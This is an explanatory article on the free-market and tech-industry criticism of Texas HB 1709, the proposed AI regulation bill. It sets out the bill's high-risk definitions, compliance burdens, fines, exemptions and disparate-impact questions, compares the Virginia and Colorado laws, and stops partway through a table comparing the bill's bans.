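# Free-market and technology-industry criticism of Texas House Bill 1709

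## What did HB 1709 propose, and who objected?

House Bill 1709 would have regulated artificial intelligence (AI) systems that heavily influence decisions about people's jobs, loans, housing or medical treatment. Giovanni Capriglione, a Republican from Tarrant County, filed it in the Texas House of Representatives on 23 December 2024, and it never became law. Free-market think tanks, anti-tax and libertarian campaigners and parts of the technology industry objected chiefly that it would cost too much, that its terms were vague and that it copied Colorado and the European Union. Less than three months after filing it, Capriglione introduced a much narrower bill in its place.

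Capriglione gave the title Texas Responsible AI Governance Act (TRAIGA) to three texts: a discussion text from October 2024 (the October draft), HB 1709, and its replacement, HB 149, which is now law. Because the three share a name, objections to one often appear in writing about another.

### Capriglione and the road to the bill

Capriglione had already led the passage of the state's consumer privacy law, the Texas Data Privacy and Security Act, in 2023. That year he and State Senator Tan Parker also passed House Bill 2060, which, as the Texas Public Policy Foundation recounts, set up an advisory council to examine how state agencies use AI. By autumn 2024 he was co-chair of that council, according to the law firm Covington's *Texas Legislature to Consider Sweeping AI Legislation in 2025* (2024). He also chaired the House select committee on AI, which Speaker Dade Phelan created.

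Pluribus News reported in *Texas lawmaker unveils sweeping AI bill for 2025* that he was also vice chair of the National Conference of State Legislatures' AI task force and sat on the steering committee of a bipartisan multistate working group on AI. His critics focused mostly on the working group, which James Maroney, a Democratic senator from Connecticut, had launched. A version of Maroney's bill had become law in Colorado in May 2024, and similar bills followed in other states, including Virginia.

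Capriglione argued that Texas should act because Congress had not. In a 2024 slide presentation, he said the threats from AI were too serious for piecemeal laws and that legislators should not wait thirty years to act, as they had with data privacy. He also thought clear rules would reassure investors.

The dispute then ran as follows.

- January 2024: The legislature's Innovation and Technology Caucus, which Capriglione chaired, asked outsiders for information and advice. He later said that more than 300 industry experts and others had contributed.
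- 28 October 2024: Capriglione emailed the 41-page October draft to interested parties. He asked for comments by 18 November, as Government Technology's *State Legislator Reveals AI Regulation Bill Draft* reported.
- 23 December 2024: He filed the revised text as HB 1709, with a proposed starting date of 1 September 2025.
- 14 March 2025: He introduced HB 149, which dropped the rules for high-risk systems. On the same day the House referred HB 1709 to the Texas House Committee on Delivery of Government Efficiency, which Capriglione himself chaired. The tracking site BillTrack50 lists no later action on it.
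- 23 April to 30 May 2025: The House passed HB 149 in April and the Senate passed an amended version on 23 May by 31 votes to 0. The House accepted the Senate's changes a week later by 121 to 17, according to LegiScan's *TX HB149* (2025).
- 22 June 2025: Governor Greg Abbott signed HB 149. Congress was then considering a moratorium on state AI laws, as IAPP's *Governor signs Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act* noted.
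- 1 January 2026: HB 149 took effect.

### How HB 1709 worked

Most of the duties in HB 1709 depended on whether an AI system was classified as high-risk. That classification was based on how the system was used, regardless of its size or technical design. The filed text, Capriglione's *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act*, bases the classification on two definitions, which a lender's credit-scoring model can illustrate. Suppose a software company builds the model, a reseller licenses it to a large bank in Texas, and the bank uses it when customers apply for car loans.

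HB 1709 defined a consequential decision as one with a material, legal or similarly significant effect on a consumer's access to, or the cost or terms of, any of thirteen things. These included financial services, employment, housing, insurance, education, health care and criminal sentencing. A bank would therefore make a consequential decision by refusing a loan or by offering one at a noticeably higher interest rate.

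The model also had to be a substantial factor in that decision, which meant that its score was considered in making the decision, was likely to alter the outcome, and weighed more than any other single factor. A bank that looked first at the applicant's income and used the score only to settle doubtful cases could plausibly argue that its model was not high-risk. Capriglione's October draft, *Texas Responsible AI Governance Act*, had left much less room for that argument. It used the term "contributing factor", which covered any factor meant for consideration, alone or alongside other criteria, so the score would have made the model high-risk even if it ranked well below income.

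The definition of a consumer narrowed the bill's scope further. It covered Texas residents acting in an individual or household context and excluded anyone acting in a commercial or employment context. The bill therefore covered a family's car loan but apparently not a shopkeeper's business loan. The employment exclusion is hard to reconcile with the bill's list of consequential decisions, which included employment, since a job applicant is arguably acting in an employment context.

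Once the model was high-risk, all three companies owed consumers reasonable care. This is the ordinary negligence standard, which asks whether a party took the precautions a sensible person would take against foreseeable harm. The harm in question was algorithmic discrimination, which HB 1709 defined as unlawful discrimination against a protected class arising when an AI system is deployed. Beyond that, the duties differed with a company's place in the chain:

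- The software company was the developer. Before supplying the model it had to give the bank a written report on the model's proper uses, its known limits and the kind of data behind it.
- The reseller was the distributor. It had to pull the model from the market if it knew, or had reason to know, that the model did not comply.
- The bank was the deployer. It had to complete an impact assessment, a written review of the system's purpose, data, risks and safeguards, and repeat it every year. It also had to tell applicants that they were dealing with AI and how the AI might affect the decision, and to suspend a model that did not comply.

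A bank that put its own name on the model, or modified it in a way that raised the risk of discrimination, would also have taken on the developer's duties. Companies that met the federal Small Business Administration's definition of a small business would have been exempt.

The attorney general would enforce the bill. If he had reasonable cause to suspect that the bank's model was unlawfully rejecting applicants because of their ethnicity, he could demand to see the impact assessment and risk management policy. He would have to give the bank 30 days' written notice before suing. The bank could avoid the suit by fixing the problem in that time and documenting the fix; otherwise, it would face a fine. The paperwork could also help the bank, because a company that had carried out its listed duties would be presumed to have used reasonable care unless the attorney general showed otherwise. Rejected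 applicants could not sue under the bill, but they could complain to the attorney general. They could also demand an explanation from the bank and appeal, at least where the decision had harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights.

Three other parts of the bill drew criticism or praise. It banned certain uses of AI, including subliminal manipulation, social scoring and the production of unlawful sexual images. It created a "sandbox" in which approved companies could test systems for up to 36 months without meeting all the usual rules. It also set up a ten-member Texas Artificial Intelligence Council, administratively part of the governor's office, to advise state agencies, recommend changes in the law and adopt rules.

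### The critics, and the versions they had read

Much of the best-known criticism predates HB 1709 and concerns the October draft. Some of it did not apply to the bill that Capriglione later filed. Orrick's *The Texas Responsible AI Governance Act* (2025), a law firm briefing dated a month after the filing, still described the draft's "contributing factor" test and limited right for private parties to sue, neither of which was in HB 1709.

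Dean Ball, then a research fellow at the Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University, criticised both versions of the bill in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional. He attacked the October draft in *California, Hold My Beer* and discussed the filed bill in *Texas Plows Ahead*, published on 2 January 2025. In the second essay, he credited Capriglione with adopting the stricter "substantial factor" test, removing some wording on discriminatory effects, and ending private lawsuits. He still considered HB 1709 the most aggressive AI regulation in America with a serious chance of passing. He was slightly off in describing the October draft, which did leave "substantial factor" undefined, as he wrote, but used "contributing factor" as its working test and defined that term.

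Ball's most quoted warning, from his first essay, was that the bill would accidentally outlaw GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's leading models. He was writing about the October draft, which banned systems merely capable of inferring a person's emotions without consent, or of inferring traits such as sex from biometric data like a voice recording. HB 1709 had no ban on inferring emotions, and its ban on inferring personal traits covered only systems built or deployed for that specific purpose. Yet Meyer (2025), in the Fortune article *Texas legislature to consider tough AI bill*, reported the GPT-4o warning as a criticism of HB 1709. The filed bill did ban systems capable of producing certain unlawful sexual images, which may have given the warning a different basis from the one Ball had argued in the autumn.

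Adam Thierer, a senior fellow at the R Street Institute, a libertarian think tank, wrote his main essay about the October draft. In that essay, the institute's *Texas Should Reject the European Path Toward AI Regulation*, he quoted the "contributing factor" test and objected to regulating hypothetical harms in advance when discrimination was already illegal. He liked the sandbox and a grant scheme for training workers. In March 2025 he welcomed HB 149 as "a sensible course correction", according to Pluribus News' *Capriglione introduces overhauled AI bill in Texas*. When legislators approved the final version, he said it was better than before but "still represents excessive regulation".

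He was also one of 24 people who signed an open letter to Texas legislators, which the R Street Institute published as *Coalition Urges Texas Lawmakers Against Heavy-Handed Regulation Of AI*. The letter, too, was about the October draft, which is linked in the copy that Texas Policy Research (2024) posted in December. The first signatory listed is Grover Norquist, president of Americans for Tax Reform, an anti-tax group. Americans for Tax Reform reported on its site that Norquist wanted Texas to follow Utah's lighter law instead. Many of the signatories worked for groups outside Texas, including some in Minnesota and Oklahoma, which makes sense because one of their stated fears was that other states would copy the Texas bill.

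Americans for Prosperity, a free-market advocacy group, had two signatories, its Texas director and its technology analyst James Czerniawski. After HB 1709 had been replaced, Czerniawski (2025) likened HB 1709 to a Virginia bill that Governor Glenn Youngkin had just vetoed, in the group's testimony on HB 149 on 26 March 2025.

Two think tanks criticised HB 1709 itself. The Reason Foundation, a libertarian research organisation, named the bill by number in *Proposed artificial intelligence legislation would drive innovation out of Texas* and predicted that it would discourage investment. In *Texas Could Blow Its Shot at Leading the AI Revolution*, the foundation's sister magazine, Reason, later described the "original text" of HB 149 as modelled on Europe's AI Act, a description that fits HB 1709 far better.

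The other was the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank in Washington. Its senior policy manager, Hodan Omaar, told Meyer that existing anti-discrimination law already applied to AI and that any broad new rules should come from the federal government. ITIF is the only critic in this group whose corporate backing is documented in press coverage of the bill. Meyer named Alphabet and Microsoft among its funders. Ball pointed out in his first essay that Microsoft and Google, which Alphabet owns, were also members of the Future of Privacy Forum, the non-profit that facilitated the multistate working group. Their funding of ITIF therefore does not show that they were simply against the bill.

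The technology trade groups were less uniform in their response than the think tanks. NetChoice, which represents online businesses, welcomed Capriglione's proposal. Its press release *Texas Lawmakers Should Consider Balanced AI Rules to Protect Texans and Innovation*, apparently about the October draft, called the text "a good start" with "a few concerning provisions", and its president, Steve DelBianco, thanked Capriglione for inviting comment. Ball was probably thinking of this statement when he complained that even habitual opponents of technology regulation were calling the draft a good start. NetChoice later formally opposed a different bill, HB 149, in testimony to the House committee, mainly over provisions on political viewpoints and content moderation that had not been in HB 1709.

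Chamber of Progress, another technology trade group, has only an indirect documented connection to the Texas debate. Writing in Cardinal News' *Virginia leads the country in tech talent* (2025), the group estimated that complying with Virginia's HB 2094, which Youngkin vetoed, would cost companies in that state $290 million.

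## How heavy would the burden have been, and would it have hurt startups and open-source AI?

HB 1709 would have required larger companies to write formal assessments of any AI that dominated their decisions about people, and to renew them every year. It would probably have required fewer assessments than Ball predicted, and the large fines he calculated would have applied only to companies that ignored a warning. Most startups would have been exempt until they grew. Open-source developers would have had less protection, because their exemption depended on what other people did with their models.

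### The three documents

Capriglione's filed text called for three main documents.

| Document | Who writes it | Main contents | When to renew it |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-Risk Report | Developer, before supplying the system | Proper uses, known limits, performance measures, discrimination risks, type of training data | Within 30 days of a modification |
| Risk management policy | Developer and deployer, before deployment | How the company finds, records and reduces discrimination risks | No fixed date |
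| Impact assessment | Deployer | Purpose, discrimination risks and remedies, data used, monitoring, cybersecurity | Every year, and within 90 days of a substantial modification |

The bill offered some shortcuts. A company could use one risk policy for several systems, as long as it considered each of them. It could also match the policy to its own size and complexity, and reuse an impact assessment written to comply with another law if that assessment was reasonably similar to the one the bill required.

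Developers of generative AI would also have had to keep detailed records of their training data. In Bloomberg Government's *Overbroad Texas AI Bill Threatens Innovation and Economic Growth* (2025), Oliver Roberts, a lawyer who co-founded a legal AI company, called this duty highly burdensome because large language models learn from trillions of data points. The bill did not require an entry for each one, but it left the level of detail to federal guidance.

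The Transparency Coalition, which campaigns for AI transparency laws, thought such complaints absurd. Its *FAQ for Texas TRAIGA skeptics* (2025) argued that record-keeping is a normal part of any business and that AI companies already log the information the bill required. That is plausible for a developer, which needs to know how its own system performs. It is less convincing for a retailer that buys a hiring tool, because the retailer would have had to analyse the tool's discrimination risks and describe its cybersecurity, which is more than filing records it already holds.

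### Ball's hiring example

In a January 2025 essay in Hyperdimensional, Ball imagines a company that uses seven AI systems, each from a different developer, to fill one job. The systems write the job description, target advertisements on social media, block bots from the application page, filter applicants, contact candidates and schedule interviews, extract information from résumés, and set the salary. Ball thought each use would probably need its own impact assessment. If the company wrote no assessments, perhaps because it had never heard of the law, he estimated its fines at $350,000 to $1.4 million.

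The bill set a fine of $50,000 to $100,000 for most violations, so seven missing assessments would cost between $350,000 and $700,000. To reach $1.4 million, the company would need about two violations for each use, for example if it also failed to follow its risk policy. Seven fines of $200,000 would give the same total, but the bill reserved that maximum for banned uses and for violations that a company could not cure, and a company can cure a missing assessment by writing it.

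The attorney general's 30-day notice would have alerted the company in Ball's example to the law and given it a chance to comply without paying anything. It would have had to write the missing assessments in that time, change its internal policies if necessary, and tell the new AI council and, where possible, the affected consumers. Writing seven assessments in a month would be a lot of work, but Ball's figures leave this option out.

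A company that continued a violation after being found in breach could have paid more than he calculated. The bill added a fine of up to $40,000 a day in such cases, which at the maximum rate would total $1.4 million in 35 days.

Ball was right that Capriglione had raised the fines sharply. The October draft had set most of them at $5,000 to $10,000, a tenth of the figures in HB 1709. But companies no longer faced private lawsuits. The Reason Foundation missed this change and warned that individuals could still sue over banned systems. The Texas Civil Justice League, a business group that campaigns for limits on litigation, noticed it but was not much reassured. It expected consumers unhappy with a company's answer to an appeal to go to the attorney general instead of suing, which could lead to an investigation and "immense" penalties.

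The company probably would not have needed seven assessments, because one assessment could cover a comparable set of systems. It might have combined the résumé reader with the applicant filter, but it could hardly have combined the advertising system with the salary calculator.

An AI system was high-risk only if it outweighed every other factor in a consequential decision. The applicant filter is the clearest case, since no other factor affected the decision for the people it rejected. The salary system would also qualify if managers normally followed its figure, because the bill covered the terms of a job as well as access to one. A bot detector that locked out a genuine applicant might qualify too, since the bill exempted fraud detection and cybersecurity tools unless they were a substantial factor in a consequential decision.

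The other four are weaker. Advertising software can determine who hears about a job, but the social media platform arguably deploys it, and the employer only buys the advertisement. It is hard to name a decision about a particular applicant in which the most important factor is the wording of the job description or the interview calendar. Software that only copies qualifications out of résumés leaves the judgement to someone else.

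Ball would reply that people and software make countless decisions during one hire. If each step counts as a separate decision, the software that carries it out will usually be the biggest factor in that decision, but most of the seven systems would fall outside the bill if the only decision that counts is whom to hire. The bill covered "any decision" with a material or similarly significant effect on access to employment. The words "any decision" give Ball some support, but the required effect probably excludes trivial steps such as scheduling.

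Ball also predicted that companies would constantly rewrite these documents, because developers modify leading language models almost every month. But HB 1709 counted a modification as substantial only if it was deliberate and reasonably increased the risk of algorithmic discrimination, so making a model faster or more accurate would not have counted by itself. Even if every monthly update had counted, a deployer could arguably have covered three of them in one assessment under the 90-day allowance.

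He had a better case about the burden on developers. Because of a drafting error, the bill required new information whenever someone "intentionally or substantially" modified a system. Read literally, that could include any deliberate update. Developers would also have had to test each new version to see whether it raised the risk of discrimination.

It is unclear whether the bill even covered the hiring in this example, because its definition of a consumer had an employment exclusion. Virginia's HB 2094 had a similar exclusion, which WilmerHale's *Comprehensive AI Bill Poised for Governor's Signature in Virginia* (2025) interpreted as a carve-out for employers using AI. On that interpretation, HB 1709 would have required none of the seven assessments. But that interpretation would also have made the bill's express mention of employment almost pointless, a result courts generally try to avoid.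 Ball assumed that the bill covered hiring, and a cautious employer would have done the same.

So a large employer would probably have needed two or three assessments, each renewed annually, rather than the seven Ball counted. His broader complaint still holds, because the bill applied to ordinary companies as well as technology firms, and they would have had to examine even their mundane uses of AI, probably with a lawyer's help, to find out which ones the bill covered.

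### Startups and the companies that outgrow the exemption

The Reason Foundation argued that HB 1709 would give large, established companies an advantage in the AI market. The usual reasoning is that a big company can spread the cost of lawyers and paperwork over far more sales than a small one.

The bill limited the burden on startups by exempting small businesses. The federal Small Business Administration sets the size limits for each industry by revenue or number of employees, so the exemption would have covered firms with far more than a handful of staff. It was also unusually complete, covering the bill's entire main chapter, including the bans, so a small business could apparently have built a social scoring system without breaking this particular law. HB 149 later dropped the exemption.

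Critics replied that successful startups do not stay small. Roberts argued that startups would still have to check whether they qualified for the exemption and prepare for heavy duties "once they exit small business status". The Reason Foundation thought the exemption did little for mid-sized firms or for startups hoping to grow. Both critics pointed out that the sandbox offered only temporary relief. The Transparency Coalition saw the delay as an advantage, since it would let startups comply once they had the resources.

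The critics have the stronger argument about mid-sized companies. The bill had no transition period for a company that crossed the federal limit. Such a company could have scaled its risk policy to its size, but its impact assessments would have had to contain everything a national bank's did. But the claim that the bill favoured big business is mostly wrong for companies well below the limit, because their larger competitors would have had duties that they did not.

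The bill might have created work even for exempt startups, because of their customers' obligations. If a startup sold a credit-scoring model to a large bank, the bank would still have had to assess the model and would probably have asked the startup for the necessary information. The law would not have required the startup to answer, but it might have done the paperwork anyway to avoid losing the sale.

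Another provision, which Ball, Roberts and the Reason Foundation did not mention, favoured big companies more directly. A company that built a high-risk system for its own use would not have had to write an impact assessment unless it also supplied the system to an unaffiliated company. A corporation with its own AI engineers could therefore have built a hiring tool and skipped the assessment, while a mid-sized competitor that bought a similar tool would have had to write one every year.

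### Open-source developers

Ball described HB 1709's exemption for developers of open-source AI as "bordering on nonsensical". He mainly objected that developers who publish a model cannot control what other people do with it.

The bill defined an open-source system as one that anyone could use, modify and share for any purpose without asking permission. The system also had to come with enough information about its training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system, given similar data, the source code and the model's weights. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model on their own computers.

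The exemption itself then added further conditions:

- The weights and technical architecture had to be public.
- The system could not be in use as a high-risk system.
- The developer had to take reasonable steps to ensure that nobody could use it as a high-risk system without substantially modifying it.

Ball thought the bill defined open source in two different ways. It makes more sense to read the two passages together, since the exemption applies to an "open source artificial intelligence system", which is the term the bill defines. Read that way, the exemption is even narrower than he suggested. Many popular "open" models come with public weights but little detail about their training data, so they would not have met the definition, whether or not their developers met the other conditions.

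The conditions on use would have caused trouble even for a developer that published everything. Suppose a laboratory releases a general language model, and a bank downloads it and tells it to rank loan applicants. The bank can do this with a written instruction, without modifying the model. The laboratory cannot see what happens on the bank's computers. It could train the model to refuse such requests, but anyone with the weights can retrain it to remove the refusals. If the laboratory forbade high-risk uses in its licence, the model would not count as open source, because people would no longer be free to use it for any purpose.

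The requirement to take only "reasonable steps" would not have protected the laboratory. Once the bank used the model on loan applications, the model was in use as a high-risk system, and the exemption made no allowance for a developer that did not know about this use.

Ball also said that every provision, including liability, would probably apply to open-source developers, but the bill's text does not fully support this. A developer's duty of care extended only to the "intended and contracted uses" of its system. A laboratory that had never intended its model for lending, and had no contract with the bank, would have had a good defence. The bill also gave the developer's duties to any company that made an ordinary system high-risk by changing its purpose. In this case that would be the bank, although the bill did not expressly release the laboratory from those duties.

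It is unclear whether a laboratory that put a high-risk system online for anyone to download would have had to write a High-Risk Report. The bill required developers to write one before "providing" such a system to a deployer, but did not say whether a public download counted as providing it. Commercial laboratories might have been exempt as small businesses, but non-profit and university laboratories could not have been, because the federal definition of a small business covers only businesses run for profit.

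### What Virginia and Colorado add

Ball, Roberts and the Reason Foundation did not estimate the total cost of complying with HB 1709. The closest substitute is Chamber of Progress's February 2025 estimate of $290 million for Virginia's HB 2094. Adam Kovacevich, the group's chief executive, added in Cardinal News that each model update would bring further costs. The $290 million figure is uncertain. CIO Dive also reported it, but the R Street Institute gave the group's estimate as "nearly $30 million", and the law firm Ogletree Deakins repeated the lower figure, crediting it to "industry analysts".

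The lower figure may be a mistake, or it may cover only AI developers, as R Street and Ogletree Deakins both described it, whereas Kovacevich wrote of Virginia's "AI stakeholders". Neither he nor CIO Dive explained how the group did its calculation. Kovacevich valued the state's whole AI sector at $1.71 billion, so $290 million would be about 17 per cent of it. That is hard to believe unless much of the cost would have fallen on ordinary businesses that use AI.

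Other figures from Virginia are no more helpful. The Virginia Institute for Public Policy (2025), which opposed the bill, predicted that small businesses could pay between $10,000 and $500,000 a year, a fiftyfold range, and large corporations more than $10 million. The Virginia Legislative Information System's *State Fiscal Impact Statement* (2025) covered only the government's own costs and forecast that the attorney general would need three more staff. The R Street Institute, in *R Street Testimony in Opposition to VA HB 2094*, put the annual cost of enforcement at $425,475 and complained that no state agency had studied the wider economic effect.

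None of these estimates would apply directly to Texas. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025) objected that Virginia's bill had no explicit relief for small businesses, but HB 1709 included such relief.

Governor Youngkin vetoed the Virginia bill on 24 March 2025, ten days after Capriglione had introduced HB 149. He said it would harm job creation and investment and place "an especially onerous burden on smaller firms and startups" that lack large legal departments. The critics' argument had persuaded a Republican governor, but his veto added no new evidence about the cost.

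Colorado, which passed its law in 2024, could have provided that evidence. Governor Jared Polis, a Democrat, signed it despite worrying that it would create "a complex compliance regime". The task force he then set up to deal with the problems finished in January 2025 with many disagreements unresolved. Legislators postponed the law's start date from February to 30 June 2026, as Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape* recounts. In April 2026 a federal court stayed enforcement, according to Illinois Lawyer Now's *The Colorado AI Act Everyone Was Preparing For No Longer Exists* (2026). The US Department of Justice and Elon Musk's company xAI had both joined a lawsuit arguing that the law was unconstitutional.

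Polis signed a replacement on 14 May 2026, before the old law took effect. ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* explains that the new law drops the duty of care and the annual impact assessments. Companies must still keep records and tell people about their use of AI. People can ask for a human to reconsider a decision that goes against them. Fines can reach $20,000 per violation, and companies normally have 60 days to fix a problem.

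Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* also exempts much of Ball's hiring example. It excludes advertising, routine scheduling, and tools that only draft or organise information for a person to review. Those exclusions exempt the job description, the advertisements, the interview calendar and probably the résumé reader. A separate exclusion for fraud prevention and cybersecurity may exempt the bot detector. The applicant filter and the salary system remain covered, and the law expressly counts job applicants as consumers.

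The Colorado law is broader than HB 1709 in two respects. It applies when AI is a more than minimal factor in a decision, even if AI does not outweigh everything else. It also has no exemption based on company size, as Zweifel-Keegan (2026) noted in *A view from DC* on 20 November.

Colorado's narrower replacement law should take effect on 1 January 2027 unless xAI's lawsuit delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). The state must adopt detailed rules by the same date. It published a first draft in August and took comments until 26 October, according to the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*. Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reported that technology, banking and other business groups had objected to the tight schedule.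 Writing for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) asked for at least twelve months after the final rules in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, and complained that the state had published no figures on what compliance would cost businesses. There are no such figures from the 2024 law because Colorado never put it into practice.

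## Were the bill's standards too vague?

HB 1709 left several important points unclear, including what counted as "ethical" AI and how a company should determine whether an AI system outweighed every other factor in a decision. But its definition of discrimination was narrower than Ball suggested, because it covered only discrimination that other laws already prohibited. His warning about GPT-4o was largely sound when he made it, and Capriglione later removed the wording that prompted it.

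### Discrimination without intent

Disparate impact is a legal theory under which a practice can be discriminatory because of its unequal effects, even if nobody intended them. Suppose an employer screens job applicants with an AI tool that passes 60 per cent of the men and 40 per cent of the women. The tool gives extra marks for an unbroken work history, which more of the men have, though nobody designed it to prefer men.

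Federal guidelines include a rough test for such gaps, the "four-fifths rule" (Code of Federal Regulations, 2024). Agencies generally treat a pass rate below 80 per cent of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. The women's rate is about 67 per cent of the men's, so the tool fails this test, which would have required at least 240 women to pass.

Failing the test does not make the tool illegal. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), an opinion from the Justice Department's legal advisers, sets out the three steps of an employment case:

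1. The women must show that the tool caused the gap.
2. The employer must then show that the tool is related to the job and consistent with business necessity.
3. If the employer succeeds, the women can still win by showing that it refuses to adopt an equally effective alternative with a smaller gap.

The theory dates from *Griggs v. Duke Power*, a 1971 case about an employer that required a high school education or a passing score on an intelligence test. The Supreme Court ruled against the company because neither requirement was significantly related to doing the job well. In 1991 Congress wrote the theory into Title VII, the main federal law on employment discrimination.

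The definition of algorithmic discrimination in Capriglione's first text, an October draft, covered "unlawful differential treatment or impact" that disfavoured people because of a protected trait. In his second, HB 1709, it covered "unlawful discrimination of a protected classification". He also cut a phrase about the "intentional or unintentional use" of AI from the bill's statement of purpose.

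The new definition probably changed little, because both versions contained the word "unlawful" and required a violation of state or federal law. If the women could win under Title VII, the tool's results would have counted as algorithmic discrimination under either version. Ball therefore overstated the reach of the October draft when he wrote that someone suing would "simply need to show" a disparate impact.

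### Ball's argument about disparate impact

In his January essay in Hyperdimensional, Ball argued that HB 1709 still depended on disparate impact, in three steps:

- Courts have long accepted disparate-impact claims, so a company can be liable for discrimination it did not intend.
- HB 1709 gave companies a duty of reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, and its definition of that term did not exclude disparate impact.
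- The paperwork would make little sense if only intentional discrimination counted. Companies would just be writing, in his words, "I am not intentionally discriminating against people."

The first step is true of only some laws. The Supreme Court accepts disparate-impact claims under Title VII and, since a 2015 case against a Texas housing agency, under the Fair Housing Act. It does not let individuals bring them under Title VI, which covers organisations that receive federal money.

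The word "unlawful" protects companies less than it might seem to. Title VII applies to employers, employment agencies, unions and training programmes, but HB 1709 would have added duties for the company that built an applicant-screening tool and the reseller that supplied it. The duty also concerned foreseeable risks, so a company could have breached it by ignoring an obvious danger, even if no applicant had yet been harmed. But a company that took sensible precautions would have met the duty even if its tool turned out to discriminate.

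The bill's presumption of reasonable care would have given companies further protection, but Capriglione's wording was circular. The presumption applied to companies that had complied with Subchapter A, which included the duty of reasonable care. A court would probably have required compliance with only the subchapter's other duties, since otherwise the presumption would have had no effect.

Ball's third step is his most persuasive. HB 1709 required impact assessments to analyse "reasonably foreseeable" risks of discrimination, wording that fits unintended discrimination better than a company's own deliberate bias. The most natural reading is that the bill covered disparate impact wherever another law did, although an assessment might also have revealed that a supplier had deliberately used sex as an input, and the notices to consumers would have been useful whatever the definition of discrimination.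 Capriglione's replacement bill, HB 149, settled the question by requiring intent.

### The federal retreat since 2025

HB 1709 borrowed its definition of discrimination from other laws, so the definition would have changed whenever those laws did. In April 2025 President Trump ordered the federal government to stop enforcing disparate-impact liability, and agencies have since abandoned it one after another.

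- September 2025: The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, told its investigators to close all pending disparate-impact charges, according to the law firm Dorsey & Whitney (2025).
- December 2025: The Justice Department (2025) eliminated disparate-impact liability from its Title VI rules. The Labor Department did the same in July 2026, as HR Dive reported.
- April 2026: The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau published a rule that removed disparate impact from its lending regulations from 21 July, according to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026).
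- June 2026: The Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the EEOC's guidelines were unconstitutional because they pressured employers to take race into account.
- August 2026: The Federal Trade Commission gave up disparate-impact cases, according to Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*.
- October 2026: The White House received the EEOC's proposal to withdraw its hiring guidelines, which include the four-fifths rule, as Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported.

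Under the June opinion's interpretation, the employer in the example could defend its tool just by showing that it was "rational, convenient, or helpful" for a valid business purpose. The Justice Department announced that employers could use aptitude tests and criminal-background checks without fearing liability simply because groups had different results. However, the rejected women could still sue, because the opinion does not amend Title VII or end private and state-law claims, as National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) points out.

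If HB 1709 had become law, these changes would have weakened it more in some areas than in others. The Texas attorney general could still have relied on the Civil Rights Act of 1991 in a hiring case, but would have found it harder to argue that an unintended disparity in car loans was unlawful. Companies would have had to follow these changes to know what their risk policies should cover, although the underlying discrimination laws already give them a reason to do so.

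### Was discrimination already illegal?

Thierer and Omaar thought such a law was unnecessary because discrimination was "already flatly illegal", as Thierer wrote in his R Street Institute essay. Omaar told Meyer that HB 1709 would add "a third layer of regulation" on top of federal and state law.

This objection is hard to reconcile with Ball's. If the bill covered only discrimination that was already illegal, it did not create a sweeping new standard. It did add duties to look for discrimination and prevent it, and the question is whether Texas needed them.

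The best reply to Thierer and Omaar is that existing law does not by itself reveal what an automated system did. A woman rejected by the screening tool sees only her own result. She may not know that the employer used AI, let alone that the tool passed 60 per cent of the men, and she cannot win a disparate-impact case without identifying the practice that caused the gap. Grace Gedye, a policy analyst at Consumer Reports, also raised the need for information in the group's *Statement on the unveiling of a draft Texas artificial intelligence bill*. She wanted a stronger bill so that Texans would "get the information they need" when AI helps decide on their loans, homes or insurance.

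HB 1709 would have only partly met this need. The employer would have had to tell applicants which factors the system used, but not how many men and women it passed. Any such figures would have stayed in the company's files unless the attorney general had reasonable cause to demand them. But an employer that discovered that its tool had caused algorithmic discrimination would have had to notify the state and the affected applicants, who could then have sued under existing law.

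The October draft had a broader and much vaguer version of this reporting duty. It gave companies ten days to report that a system was likely to produce an "inappropriate" decision, but did not define the word. Capriglione removed that wording before he filed the bill.

### Too vague or too narrow?

Roberts argued in Bloomberg Government that the bill's definitions of "substantial factor" and "consequential decision" were circular because each relied on the other, but only the first relied on the second. HB 1709 defined a substantial factor by its role in a consequential decision, and a consequential decision by its effect on things like jobs and loans.

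His criticism that the test was vague was stronger. A factor had to be "weighed more heavily than any other", and few managers could say exactly how much weight they gave to an interview. Even a precise formula could produce an odd result. An employer might give 40 per cent of the marks for an interview and 30 per cent each for two separate AI tools, one scoring résumés and the other a video test. AI would supply 60 per cent of the marks, but neither tool would be high-risk because neither would outweigh the interview.

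Matt Scherer, a senior policy counsel at the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, thought the test was far too narrow. He largely supported the bill but told Meyer that companies could ignore it by "simply assigning a human to rubber-stamp" an algorithm's recommendations. He said companies had done this under New York City's law on AI in hiring.

On paper, a company should not have been able to avoid the bill's requirements by having a manager rubber-stamp recommendations. If a manager approves every recommendation without thinking, no other factor can weigh more in the decision. But this would have been hard to prove. The company would have said that the manager had read each application carefully, and the attorney general would have had to show otherwise, perhaps by pointing out that she approved 99 per cent of the recommendations within seconds.

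Capriglione had also made such a defence easier. The October draft required deployers to assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it. HB 1709 dropped that requirement, so a company could have given the job to a junior employee with no power to overrule the system.

### Would the October draft have outlawed GPT-4o?

Ball's warning about GPT-4o concerned the bill's bans, which applied whether or not a system was high-risk. Four of the bans in the October draft depended on what a system could do, regardless of how it was used. The text Capriglione filed kept this approach in only one of the four.

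| Subject of the ban | October draft | HB 1709 |
|---|---|---|
| Emotions | Systems "capable of" inferring them without the person's express consent | No ban |
| Race, sex, beliefs or political opinions, inferred from biometric identifiers | Systems "capable of" inferring them | Only systems with the "specific purpose" of inferring them |
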